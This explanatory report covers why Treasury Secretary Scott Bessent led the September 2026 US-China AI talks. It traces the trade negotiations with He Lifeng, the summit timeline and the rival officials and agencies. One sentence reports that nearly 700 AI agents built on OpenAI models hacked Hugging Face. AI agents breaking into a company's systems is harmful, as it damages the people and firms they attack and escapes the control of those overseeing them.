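# Scott Bessent as lead US negotiator in the September 2026 AI talks with China

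## What the September 2026 talks were, and who took part

In September 2026 the United States and China held their first official talks on artificial intelligence (AI) since Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side and Vice Premier He Lifeng the Chinese side. They met in New York on Sunday 20 September, four days before Trump was due to receive the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, at the White House. The session also covered trade and rare earths, which are metals, mostly from China, that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics.

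The two governments wanted to talk because of frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. The Reuters report *US, China to hold AI talks in September, sources say* (Chen, 2026) described both governments as weighing how to regulate models that could strengthen armed forces, help attackers break into critical infrastructure and disrupt labour markets. American and Chinese officials had discussed such risks once before, in Geneva in May 2024, when Joe Biden was president. Later that year, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions on the use of nuclear weapons. The two sides held no formal discussion of AI risks for two years after the Geneva meeting, according to the newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

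### The people

Bessent ran a hedge fund before he became Treasury Secretary in January 2025. The post is roughly that of a finance minister elsewhere. The secretary manages the federal government's borrowing, oversees tax collection, monitors the banking system, administers financial sanctions and advises the president on the economy. Technology policy and export controls are not core parts of the job. The Commerce Department runs export controls, which require a licence to sell certain goods, such as advanced AI chips, to China. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reports that Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC in May 2026 that he had no knowledge of approvals for Nvidia's H200 AI chip and that such decisions belonged to Commerce.

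He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, has overseen economic policy since 2023. He previously ran the National Development and Reform Commission, China's state planning agency. Reuters calls him Bessent's "protocol counterpart", meaning the Chinese official of matching rank and duties with whom Bessent would normally deal.

Jamieson Greer, the third principal in New York, is the US Trade Representative, the cabinet member who negotiates trade agreements. Greer is a trade lawyer who worked in the same office during Trump's first term. Bessent, Greer and He had been negotiating over tariffs since a weekend of talks in Geneva in May 2025. After those talks, the two governments issued a joint statement, which the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures a Historic Trade Win* (2025) called their first on trade in many years.

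### From the Beijing summit to the September reports

The first report naming Bessent appeared a week before the two presidents agreed to hold AI talks. On 6 May 2026 the Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the matter, wrote that Washington and Beijing were weighing official discussions on AI and might put the subject on the agenda of the coming summit. It said Bessent was leading the American side and Beijing had not yet designated a counterpart. Reuters summarised the article the same day and said it could not immediately verify the report. The Decoder's *The US and China are considering formal talks on AI* adds, from the same Journal article, that China had so far involved Liao Min, a vice finance minister. If that is right, the early contacts ran through the finance ministries on both sides.

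Rush Doshi, who led the American negotiators in the Biden years, has said that China sent its foreign ministry rather than a technical agency, and that this limited what the talks could achieve. Who should take part was therefore already in question in May, before anyone had set a date for the September talks.

Trump visited China from 13 to 15 May and held talks with Xi on the morning of 14 May at the Great Hall of the People in Beijing, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). Bessent was the first to speak about the planned AI talks. He told reporters what they would be for, and counted "AI protocols" among the three most important achievements of the visit, along with trade and investment. China confirmed the plan on 19 May, when the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said, in answer to a question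 from the state broadcaster CCTV, that the two heads of state had "agreed to launch government-to-government dialogue on AI", according to the official transcript, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on May 19, 2026* (2026). Guo gave no date, agenda or names. The Star's *Beijing says China, US should work together to promote AI governance* (2026) treated his answer as confirmation of what Bessent had already said.

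The White House did not match this in writing. Its fact sheet on the summit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers Iran, North Korea, Boeing aircraft, beef, poultry and rare earths. It also announces a Board of Investment and a Board of Trade, the latter to manage trade in goods that neither side regards as sensitive. It does not mention AI. The American account of the AI agreement therefore came only from remarks by Bessent, whom the Journal had already described as leading the discussions.

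Bessent also gave the only timetable. In May he said that meetings could start "within the next four to eight weeks", which would have meant mid-July at the latest. Beijing never confirmed this, and the New York meeting did not take place until about eighteen weeks after the summit.

On 21 July Chen published the first firm report of the month in which the two countries would hold AI talks. Five people familiar with the matter told him they would take place in September, probably before Xi's visit on the 24th. Four of the five said that Bessent would lead for the United States. Three said that the other participants, the agenda and the location were still being discussed. One said that the Chinese authorities would spend the next month deciding which ministries to send, and that they wanted technical discussions rather than political ones. The White House, the State Department and the Treasury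 did not immediately respond to Reuters. Beijing had made no public comment on the talks since confirming in May that they would take place.

Meanwhile, the usual negotiators kept working. At the end of July, Bessent and Greer spoke to He by video for more than an hour to prepare for Xi's visit. Axios' *Bessent sets stage for Xi visit in high-level China talk* (2026) describes the call as groundwork for trade deals.

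AI had become a more pressing subject by early September because OpenAI and outside researchers had just disclosed that in July nearly 700 AI agents built on OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 4 September Chen reported, citing two sources, that the two governments were preparing a dialogue for the middle of the month. According to the report, the talks would be the first official ones of Trump's second term "devoted exclusively to AI", and Bessent would lead the American team.

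It was less clear who would lead the Chinese side. One of the two sources said that He Lifeng could lead it, as Bessent's protocol counterpart, but that Beijing might consider others, such as Ding Xuexiang. Ding sits on the seven-man Politburo Standing Committee, the Communist Party's top body, and coordinates China's policy on technology, AI and semiconductors. The same source thought that Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, and Yin Hejun, China's science and technology minister, might also attend. Both sources cautioned that the agenda and participants were not yet settled.

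In the 4 September version of the story, a Treasury spokesperson said that no meeting was planned. Another version, Reuters' *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026), instead quotes a White House official as saying that there was "currently no planned AI-related meeting in mid-September". Bessent had said only that he had "limited" exchanges on AI with Chinese officials at a G20 finance ministers' meeting that week.

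### The meeting in New York

On 16 September, twelve days after the Treasury's denial, Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says* that Bessent had said on the record that the United States was open to discussing shared risks with China. Their other sources described several hours of meetings planned for that weekend in New York, with a flexible agenda covering AI, trade, rare earths and other economic issues. The next day, The Star's *Scott Bessent confirms weekend meeting with He Lifeng* (2026) reported that Bessent had confirmed the meeting, which it described as the final preparation for the summit.

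The venue was JPMorgan Chase's Manhattan headquarters, with a start planned for 10.30 a.m. A person familiar with the planning told Reuters that the building was chosen because the United Nations General Assembly was about to bring heavy security to Manhattan and the bank had agreed to lend its premises. AsiaOne carried the Reuters story as *US Treasury's Bessent, China's He to meet on Sunday at JPMorgan headquarters* (2026). The bank had no part in the talks.

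According to The Straits Times' *US Treasury's Bessent and China's He Lifeng meet ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026), Bessent and He began talks on Sunday, with Greer also taking part. The principals were expected to talk all day, and lower-ranking officials might continue on Monday. Bessent and Greer spoke to reporters late on Sunday. Bessent said the two sides had agreed to meet again but gave no details, according to Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). Greer said the day's work would lay the groundwork for a successful summit.

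The agency reports from that day name only Bessent, Greer and He from the two delegations, so it is unclear whether Kratsios, Yin or any other technology official attended. China's lead negotiator was He, who already handled trade, rather than Ding Xuexiang.

US and Chinese officials discussed AI in a session that also covered trade and rare earths, rather than in the stand-alone AI safety meeting that Reuters' sources had described on 4 September. *US, Chinese officials talk trade, AI ahead of Xi visit* (Mueller, 2026) quotes Bessent as calling the day a "very successful engagement with the Chinese on trade and AI" and saying that the officials had picked up where they "left off in Beijing". Chinese state media went further, listing AI among the important economic and trade matters discussed, according to Reuters' *China, US had 'frank, constructive' talks in New York* (2026). The meeting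 produced plans for lower tariffs on consumer goods and farm products, as well as the American proposal that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents, which Sedensky (2026) led with in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*.

The anonymous sources in the earlier reporting were still right that talks would take place in September, before Xi's visit, that Bessent would lead them and that He was the likely counterpart. They were wrong about the format, or the plans changed later. The denials are harder to judge. A Treasury spokesperson could truthfully have said on 4 September that no meeting was planned if the two sides had not yet fixed one. The White House official's phrase, "AI-related meeting", is broad enough to cover what happened on 20 September, so either the meeting was arranged afterwards or the official was reading "mid-September"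 or "AI-related" narrowly, but nothing published shows which.

Mueller reports that the negotiators spent part of the day in New York discussing setting up a formal US-China dialogue on AI, so the session was also not yet the standing dialogue that Guo had announced in May. The phrase "first official talks" is accurate in the sense that ministers of both governments openly negotiated about AI, but the meeting was not a conference of AI specialists.

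Reuters reported in July that the location of the September talks was still under deliberation, and wrote in September that it could not determine the location. Neither report supports the claim in some secondary accounts that the talks were originally to take place in Beijing. The error likely comes from the dateline, since Chen filed both stories from Beijing. An unofficial US-China discussion of AI guardrails, held in Beijing in late August with former Australian prime minister Kevin Rudd among the participants, may have added to the confusion.

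### How Bessent came to be named

No official statement from these months appoints Bessent to the AI talks. The White House fact sheet does not mention AI, and the Chinese announcement of 19 May names no American official. His role is described only in press reports based on unnamed sources. The Journal cited unnamed people in May, and later reports cited four in July and two in September. Their agreement is some evidence that he had the role, though some of the same people may well have spoken more than once.

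Bessent's actions are better evidence of his role. He announced the purpose of the talks in May, issued the American statement before the New York meeting, sat opposite He there, and gave the account of the meeting afterwards. By then he was clearly the lead negotiator, whether or not any document said so. The closest thing to an official explanation came from an unnamed senior administration official, who told Curi and Caputo that Bessent and Greer were "the point guys on China" and that it was therefore natural for Bessent to get the job. The official cited the two men's responsibility for China and did not mention any expertise in AI.

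## The trade negotiations Bessent already led with China

When they met in New York, Bessent, Greer and He had been official negotiating partners for sixteen months. On 12 May 2025, after their first weekend of talks in Geneva, the White House announced that the two countries would set up a mechanism for further discussions on trade and economics. Its fact sheet named He Lifeng as China's representative and Bessent and Greer as the US representatives. A report on the website of China's State Council also confirmed the plan for a consultation mechanism and called He the "lead person for China-U.S. economic and trade affairs".

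The May 2025 mandate covered only trade and economics. AI entered this trade channel later, through summits that the same three people prepared.

### From Geneva to Busan

The Geneva talks ended a month in which the two countries raised tariffs on each other's goods above 100%. Each side agreed to cut its tariffs by 115 percentage points and keep an additional 10% tariff. Part of the cut was a 90-day suspension, so higher rates would return in mid-August unless the negotiators reached a further agreement. Later agreements also had expiry dates, which gave Bessent and He a reason to keep meeting.

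The deal was in trouble within weeks. According to Axios' *U.S., China reach "framework" to activate Geneva trade deal* (2025), the United States issued global restrictions on the use of certain Ascend chips, AI processors made by the Chinese company Huawei. After reports that China was holding back rare earths, the United States moved to restrict and withdraw visas for Chinese students. Trump and Xi spoke by phone for 90 minutes on 5 June and agreed to hold high-level talks immediately.

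Those talks took place in London on 9 and 10 June. RTHK's *China, US agree on trade framework after talks* (2025) described them as the first meeting of the new mechanism. He Lifeng brought the commerce minister, Wang Wentao, and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang. The American side included the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, whose department runs export controls. Li said the two sides had agreed in principle on how to carry out what the presidents had settled by telephone and the negotiators had settled in Geneva. The exact terms came out only on 26 June. According to CSIS's *London Calling*, China would speed up its reviews of rare earth export licences, while the United States would reverse its recent export controls and continue to admit Chinese students.

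The talks in Stockholm on 28 and 29 July mainly gave the two sides more time to negotiate. The White House's *Joint Statement on U.S.-China Economic and Trade Meeting in Stockholm* (2025) extended the tariff suspension for another 90 days from 12 August and named the same three representatives. On 8 August the United States began to license exports of Nvidia's H20 AI chip to China, reversing a ban from April. The *Timeline of US Trade War with China* lists this as part of the talks on rare earths, and The Express Tribune had already counted the H20 among the subjects of the Geneva and London rounds. Bessent and He were therefore dealing with AI hardware in their first summer of negotiations, as something China wanted to buy, but not yet with the dangers of AI models.

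The Madrid round, which began on 14 September, added TikTok to the talks. TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, had until 17 September to sell the app's American operations or see it shut down in the United States. Jordan Daily reported beforehand that negotiators had not discussed TikTok in Geneva, London or Stockholm, but that the Treasury had now put it on the published agenda. The two sides left Madrid with a framework for moving TikTok's American business under US-controlled ownership, although analysts had expected little more than another extension of the deadline.

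Bessent and He met again in Kuala Lumpur in late October, a few days before Trump and Xi were due to meet in Busan, South Korea. China had announced sweeping new export controls on rare earths on 9 October, and Bessent called the two days of negotiations "very tough". The presidents met on 30 October and approved the trade truce. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists its terms. China suspended the new rare-earth controls and its retaliatory tariffs. It also promised to buy at least 12 million tonnes of American soybeans in the last two months of 2025 and 25 million tonnes in each of the next three years. The United States cut the tariffs it had imposed over fentanyl by ten percentage points and kept its higher "reciprocal" tariffs suspended until 10 November 2026.

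In one concession on technology, the United States suspended for a year a new rule that extended its export controls to affiliates of companies already on its restricted lists. Export controls were not Bessent's responsibility, but they were part of a deal he had helped prepare.

### Keeping the truce going in 2026

In February 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down the fentanyl and reciprocal tariffs, because Trump had based them on an emergency-powers law. The administration opened two investigations under ordinary trade law to replace them. According to China Briefing, a 12.5% tariff over forced labour and a 7.5% tariff over industrial overcapacity would together restore the earlier 20% without exceeding the level agreed in the Busan truce. China criticised the forced-labour tariff but took no countermeasures.

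The negotiators met in Paris on 15 and 16 March. Geopolitechs' *U.S.–China Trade Talks in Paris* lists proposals for a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment, along with American complaints about supplies of yttrium, a rare earth used in jet engines. Both boards were among the results of the Beijing summit two months later. Bessent and He also met in South Korea on 13 May, the day before the presidents began their talks. Afterwards Bessent wrote that they had discussed "the economic and trade relationship between our nations", according to CNBC's *China Economy* (2026). China's commerce ministry described the meeting as an effort to resolve trade issues.

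On the video call of 30 July, Bessent pressed He Lifeng to meet China's commitments on rare earths and farm goods, and He Lifeng expressed "serious concern" about recent American measures. They also discussed how to put the two boards into operation. TTNews' *U.S.-China call lays groundwork for upcoming Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) says the two men had by then been meeting regularly for a year and a half, and credits those meetings with the thaw that made Trump's state visit possible. A source told Axios that Washington had repeatedly raised its complaints "within their trade and economic channel" and that China had continued to escalate.

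The truce had seven weeks left when the negotiators reached New York on 20 September. According to Al Jazeera's *US, China open high-level talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026), its expiry was at the top of that day's agenda. On 10 November, Sedensky's *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls for more balanced US-China trade ties* (2026) reported that the truce was now due to expire in January rather than November. Greer had spoken to He by video the week before.

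### How AI became part of the job

The ministers settled the details before the Busan meeting, and the presidents approved them there. Bessent told Fox Business that Xi opened the meeting by accepting "the consensus reached in Malaysia", which left the two leaders free to discuss larger matters. Bessent had negotiated that consensus, so the account reflects well on him, but it fits the order of events. The order was reversed in June 2025, when the presidents agreed by telephone to hold talks and their ministers were in London within days.

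The trade talks had already covered TikTok, a subject that had little to do with tariffs. This required only that one government want the matter settled and that the Treasury add it to the agenda.

When the Wall Street Journal identified Bessent as the American lead on 6 May 2026, Trump and Xi had not yet decided whether to put AI on the summit's formal agenda, according to the summary in Digital Watch's *US and China reportedly weigh AI risk talks ahead of leaders’ summit*. Bessent was therefore already responsible for AI before the two presidents reached their agreement in Beijing a week later, presumably because he was preparing the summit.

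The presidents then discussed the subject. David Lawder of Reuters (2026) reported on 14 May that the two delegations were discussing AI guardrails in Beijing. When asked on Fox News whether there had been any agreement on guardrails, Trump replied, "We talked about it" (quoted in Geopolitechs, *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*). On 19 May, China announced a government dialogue.

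From then on, the negotiators had to prepare something on AI for the next summit. Chen reported in September that Chinese officials had repeatedly stressed the importance of the AI talks in preparatory meetings with American officials. According to three sources, they regarded the talks as a major "deliverable" of the summit, meaning a result arranged in advance for the leaders to announce. Bessent was already assembling the other results for 24 September. If the White House had given AI to somebody else, a second team would have had to prepare for the same meeting and agree with his on what to offer and ask for. That would have been a practical reason to leave AI with Bessent, though no official has given it as the reason.

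Some of the work on AI went on outside the trade channel, however. Neither Bessent's published remarks on the July call nor the passages TTNews quotes from the Chinese readout mention AI, although Chen had reported nine days earlier that Bessent would lead the September talks. The two men may still have discussed it. Chen also reports that Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who co-chairs an unofficial US-China dialogue on AI, was sounding out Chinese counterparts on American proposals.

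### "The point guys on China"

The administration's only explanation is the senior official's remark in September that Bessent and Greer are the two "point guys on China". Other sources told Curi and Caputo that the New York meetings would build on earlier discussions "held in cities around the world", which fits the trade rounds from Geneva onwards.

The remark came from one unnamed official, four months after the first reports of Bessent's role, and may be an after-the-fact justification. It also applies equally to Greer, so it doesn't explain why Bessent led. Judging by their posts, Bessent was the more natural match for a vice premier in charge of economic policy, because a Treasury secretary has a broader brief than Greer, whose office exists to negotiate trade agreements. The official did not compare the two men.

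Analysts at the Asia Society, an American organisation that studies the region, reached a similar conclusion independently of that remark. In *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, they write that Trump had given Bessent authority to lead the trade negotiations, and that the AI dialogue "materialized" out of them. They also cite Bessent's long-standing interest in AI. In June, he had described himself as "one of the point people on our AI policy" (quoted in Mueller, 2026, *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries*). The trade role explains why Bessent was meeting He, and his work on AI at home made it easier to let him handle the subject once it came up.

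The Asia Society's analysts also saw a drawback. They write that the Treasury has not usually had a major role in the US government's work on AI, and that Bessent's small staff would be stretched coordinating all the agencies that wanted to be involved.

### Whom China might have sent

China eventually used its trade negotiators for the AI talks too, as one would expect if the talks were an extension of the trade negotiations. But it considered other people first, and each of them would have led to a different kind of dialogue.

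Liao Min, the vice finance minister whom reporters connected with the first AI contacts, fits the explanation well because he had been part of the trade team from the start. In a transcript of the Chinese press conference in Geneva in May 2025, published by Geopolitechs, Liao invites questions for He Lifeng. His involvement suggests that finance officials who already knew one another were discussing the idea of AI talks. As head of the Chinese delegation, though, Liao would have been well below Bessent in rank. A dialogue under him would probably have consisted of working-level talks between the finance ministry and the Treasury, with anything important referred to more senior officials.

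Sending Ding Xuexiang, who coordinates technology policy and outranks He Lifeng in the Communist Party, would have signalled that Beijing regarded AI as a top-priority technology question, separate from tariffs and soybeans. It would also have left Bessent facing someone he had no record of negotiating with, and strengthened the case for having an American technology official lead the US side.

China could also have sent its foreign ministry again, as it did to Geneva in 2024. In Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026), Melanie Hart, formerly of the State Department, criticized that choice more harshly than Rush Doshi had. She said Beijing had often sent people without technical knowledge of AI and had used the meetings mainly to gather information about the United States.

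He Lifeng had the rank to speak for the government on economic matters and sixteen months of experience with Bessent and Greer. His portfolio covers finance, domestic commerce, monetary policy and trade negotiations with the United States. It does not formally include AI, but the Asia Society's analysts believe his network still has influence in the National Development and Reform Commission, the planning agency he used to run, which has been gaining influence over AI policy. They also warn that China's formal negotiators may not control the institutions that matter most on AI, several of which belong to the security services, the internet regulator or the armed forces.

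He Lifeng's selection is weaker evidence for the trade explanation than it seems, and that explanation fits the American choice better than the Chinese one. Chen's source named He Lifeng because he was Bessent's protocol counterpart, so China may only have been matching Washington's earlier choice. Beijing was also still considering Ding in early September, only weeks before the meeting, which suggests that its officials did not see AI as automatically part of the trade negotiators' work.

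### Earlier dialogues led by the Treasury

Treasury secretaries have often led talks with China. Henry Paulson started the Strategic Economic Dialogue in 2006, with Vice Premier Wu Yi as his first counterpart. It met about twice a year until the end of the Bush administration. The talks also covered energy and the environment, and in 2008 they produced a ten-year framework for cooperation on both.

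The Obama administration split its talks with China between two departments. In the Strategic and Economic Dialogue, which began in 2009, the Treasury led the economic track and the State Department led the strategic track. The State Department also took charge of the cybersecurity working group that the two governments set up in 2013. In Trump's first term, Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin shared the trade negotiations with Trade Representative Robert Lighthizer, who dominated them by the end.

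Janet Yellen, Bessent's predecessor, set up two working groups with China in September 2023, one on economic policy and one on finance. They reported to her and to He Lifeng, and Liao Min led the Chinese side of the economic group. Both Chinese officials, who were later linked to the AI talks, were therefore already dealing with the US Treasury when the Biden administration held its own AI talks with China in Geneva in May 2024. However, the Treasury did not lead the American delegation, which came under the State Department and the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates foreign and defence policy.

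Bessent and He Lifeng prepared the summits in Trump's second term, which partly explains why the AI talks went to them. A Treasury channel with China also existed under Biden, but that was evidently not enough to give the Treasury the AI talks. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, and Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, largely prepared the summits then, and the AI dialogue that Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 went to officials from the National Security Council, the State Department and China's foreign ministry.

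## Bessent compared with the technology and security officials who could have led

The Biden administration kept AI out of the Treasury's talks with China, so Bessent's position as trade negotiator cannot by itself explain why he led on AI. Between April and September 2026, he also became one of the Trump administration's main officials on the security risks of AI inside the United States. Several other officials had jobs closer to the subject, and some had staff who could test AI models, while the Treasury had none.

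### Bessent's work on AI in 2026

On 7 April the American company Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown flaws in software, and that it would not release the model to the public. In the Brookings Institution paper *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) call this the turning point in efforts to restart official talks between the US and China. A bank can use a model like Mythos to find and repair weak points in its own systems, but a criminal can use it to find the same weak points and break in.

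The same day, Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell met Wall Street chief executives at the Treasury to make sure they knew about the risk and were taking precautions. Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) reports that many of the executives were already in Washington for an industry meeting. The account came from unnamed sources, but White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett confirmed it on Fox News. Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) quotes Hassett as saying that Bessent and Powell "went through the cyber risks" with the bankers. Warning banks about a new risk was part of Bessent's ordinary duties.

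By 14 May the Treasury was working with the 11 largest banks to make sure they patched their software, and Bessent said it would do the same with "super-regional" and community banks. He also said the government was consulting Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about their upcoming models. Lawder, who reported these remarks, doesn't say how many flaws the banks had fixed and gives no evidence of progress beyond Bessent's own confidence in a "smooth transition".

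Bessent's part in the government's dispute with Anthropic is harder to judge. The Pentagon had declared the company a "supply chain risk" because it would not make its software available to the armed forces for "all lawful uses". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to rule out mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Trump then told all agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the company went to court. On 17 April, Bessent joined a White House meeting between Amodei and Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff. According to Axios' *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026), the Treasury was among the agencies that wanted access to Mythos, and both sides hoped to keep the Pentagon dispute separate from Anthropic's dealings with the rest of the government. A source familiar with Bessent's thinking said he went because "he wants to make sure everyone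 is on the same page".

Curi and Caputo later wrote that Bessent had helped calm the dispute. But Wiles has the larger role in the April report, where a Trump adviser said the problem had gone up to her to resolve. The dispute also eased only partly. The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's newest models in June, and by late September a US appeals court had upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting.

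Bessent gained formal AI duties on 2 June, when Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register. It directs the Treasury secretary to set up an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" within 30 days. The clearinghouse is a voluntary arrangement with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure to coordinate searches for software flaws, confirm which are real, and decide which patches should go out first.

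The order also makes the Treasury one of three agencies leading the government's work on frontier models. The other two are the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects classified networks, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian networks. The three agencies must develop a classified test of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks and design a voluntary scheme under which developers give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The White House science adviser, the National Cyber Director and the Commerce Department's standards institute only advise on this work.

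Analysts offered two explanations for the Treasury's prominence. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* attributes the choice of the Treasury for the clearinghouse to the need to protect the financial sector. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, instead argues that the alternatives were weak, because CISA had lost a third of its staff and nearly all of its senior career officials, and the NSA had gone through a leadership purge. The explanations could both be true. If the Brennan Center is right, Bessent gained authority partly because the agencies with more expertise had lost people. FedScoop (2026) reported that he defended the order before the Senate Finance Committee the day after Trump signed it.

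Also in June, Bessent was one of the few cabinet members beside Trump at a G7 press conference. Leading AI chief executives and the administration were discussing an American-led effort to coordinate AI standards worldwide. Curi and Caputo add that their sources regarded Bessent as a reasonable person whom companies and infrastructure operators trusted, but do not say whether those sources worked in government or industry.

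The White House had been without an "AI czar" to coordinate AI policy since David Sacks stepped down in March. On 22 September, Gold and Talcott (2026) reported in *Bessent eyed for Trump's 'AI czar'* that three sources considered Bessent a frontrunner for the job. Three days later, just after the New York meeting, Trump ruled him out on social media. Trump wrote that Bessent did not want the post and was "doing such a great job at Treasury", according to The Straits Times' *Trump says Treasury's Scott Bessent will not be his AI czar* (2026).

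On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force (AP, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. The force has four leaders and no statutory authority (Stan, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, 2026). Bessent is not one of the four, but he was still speaking for the government on the dialogue with China in November. Trump evidently trusted him and was content to have different people handle AI policy at home and AI talks with China.

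### The officials and agencies that could have led

A senior official called Bessent and Greer the "point guys on China", which is a reason for choosing Bessent but doesn't explain why others were passed over. The reasons in this section are therefore inferences, some made by outside analysts and some based on the candidates' duties. The Chinese counterparts in the table are also inferred from matching duties, except for Yin Hejun and He Lifeng, who had already met their American counterparts.

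| Candidate | Authority over AI | Ability to test models | Likely Chinese counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scott Bessent, Treasury | Co-leads work on frontier models; runs the clearinghouse | No model testers | He Lifeng, vice premier |
| Michael Kratsios, White House science office | Advises the president | A policy office, not a testing body | Yin Hejun, science and technology minister |
| Howard Lutnick, Commerce | Export controls; voluntary testing agreements | Largest pool of testers in the government | Wang Wentao, commerce minister |
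| Sean Cairncross, National Cyber Director | Coordinates cyber policy | Network defence more than model testing | Head of the internet regulator |
| NSA | Decides which models need special handling | Strong on cyber, mostly classified | Ministry of State Security |
| State Department | Diplomacy and arms control | Little | Foreign ministry |

**Michael Kratsios** was the obvious choice by job title. He directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, helped write the administration's AI Action Plan in 2025, and already knew his Chinese counterpart, Yin Hejun. According to Chen, he told reporters that their conversation at a G20 innovation summit in North Carolina in early September had been "great".

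Kratsios's main work, though, had been to promote the American AI industry. At the North Carolina summit, the United States urged other governments not to write rules for AI, and China signed a statement to that effect. Analysts at the Asia Society write that Kratsios does not appear to have put significant effort into the governance of frontier models. In June he had also accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of copying an Anthropic model through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. That might have made a first meeting tense, although nobody has given it as a reason for not choosing him to lead. Rank could have mattered too, because Yin is a minister and He Lifeng is a vice premier and member of the Politburo. The source who told Chen that Kratsios might attend was referring to talks that Bessent would lead.

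**Howard Lutnick and CAISI.** The Commerce Department had the strongest technical claim to lead the talks. It contains the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the Asia Society says has the most expertise in the US government in evaluating frontier models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI have agreed to let CAISI test their advanced models.

Commerce also had legal power over export controls, which the Treasury did not. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards against misuse. MacCarthy and Schonander recount that three days later the government used export-control law to restrict foreign access to both models, and Anthropic withdrew Fable from public use. The government later lifted the controls on Fable but limited Mythos 5 to approved American users. Lutnick had also led high-profile AI discussions at the G20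 in September and taken part in talks with He Lifeng in London in 2025.

He may not have led for several plausible reasons, none of them official. CAISI was in turmoil. In April the White House forced out its new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked for Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told the centre to pause publishing its evaluations. The Asia Society also thinks CAISI would be an awkward diplomatic counterpart because its assessments of Chinese models have sometimes become political. CAISI's closest Chinese equivalent, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of institutes that does no testing itself, although several of its members do.

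Export controls were probably another obstacle to the commerce secretary leading the talks. MacCarthy and Schonander want the AI talks to exclude export controls entirely, which would have been difficult if the secretary who administers them had led the US side. Wang Wentao's ministry would have faced a related problem in China. It has its own trade and export tools, but higher-ranking bodies can take over cases that concern strategic technology.

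**Sean Cairncross**, the National Cyber Director, coordinates the government's cybersecurity policy from the White House. His office had a large part in drafting the June order and, according to the Asia Society, made a determined bid to become the lead agency on frontier models. The order Trump signed instead gave it a consultative role and made the Treasury one of the lead agencies. The same analysts say the office has limited weight compared with the Treasury, which is "close to the President", and that its natural concerns are ransomware, network defence and attacks by foreign states. This is the closest there is to a documented case of the Treasury prevailing over a rival, but the order covers domestic policy, not the talks.

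A cyber official would also have started the talks on cybersecurity, an especially contentious subject that recent disclosures about Chinese operations against American infrastructure had made hard to discuss. Cairncross's closest counterpart would probably have been Zhuang Rongwen, who heads China's internet regulator. The agency has relevant experience, since it requires security assessments of large language models before their public release. But it also polices online opinion, and Zhuang is a deputy head of the Communist Party's propaganda department.

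Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model", the category for which the government seeks early access. This gave the agency more say than the Treasury on a central question of frontier AI policy. But the NSA is an intelligence service that carries out cyber operations as well as defending against them, and its Chinese equivalent is probably the Ministry of State Security. Neither could easily tell the other what it knows about software flaws. The Asia Society analysts consider the NSA an unlikely participant until the scope of the dialogue is clearer. No official has confirmed that this is why the NSA did not lead, but it is the most straightforward explanation for why any of the candidates was passed over.

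State Department diplomats shared the lead in the 2024 talks, and the department has a bureau for arms control and strategic stability that could handle the military side of AI. The Asia Society doubts that arms control is the right model for talks about testing and releasing commercial products. It mentions Jacob Helberg, an under secretary who works on the supply chain for AI data centres, as another possible participant, but says he too has paid little attention to the governance of models. Choosing the State Department would also have given China a good reason to send its foreign ministry again, which lacks both the technical staff and the rank to direct the agencies that run Chinese AI policy.

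### The gap between expertise and authority

These comparisons show what the Asia Society paper calls the "expertise-authority gap". Officials who know how to test advanced models generally cannot decide how to act on the results, and officials who can decide generally have nobody to do the testing. The analysts see the same gap in both countries and expect it to hinder cooperation even when both presidents want to cooperate.

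They divide governing frontier AI into five functions: evaluating what a model can do, reviewing the risks to national security, weighing the effects on industry, conducting the diplomacy, and obtaining a political decision. No American agency performs all five. CAISI tests models but cannot license or block them. The NSA can assess threats but is not set up to study a model's general behaviour or the conditions under which a company sells it. The State Department can negotiate but has no authority over the companies.

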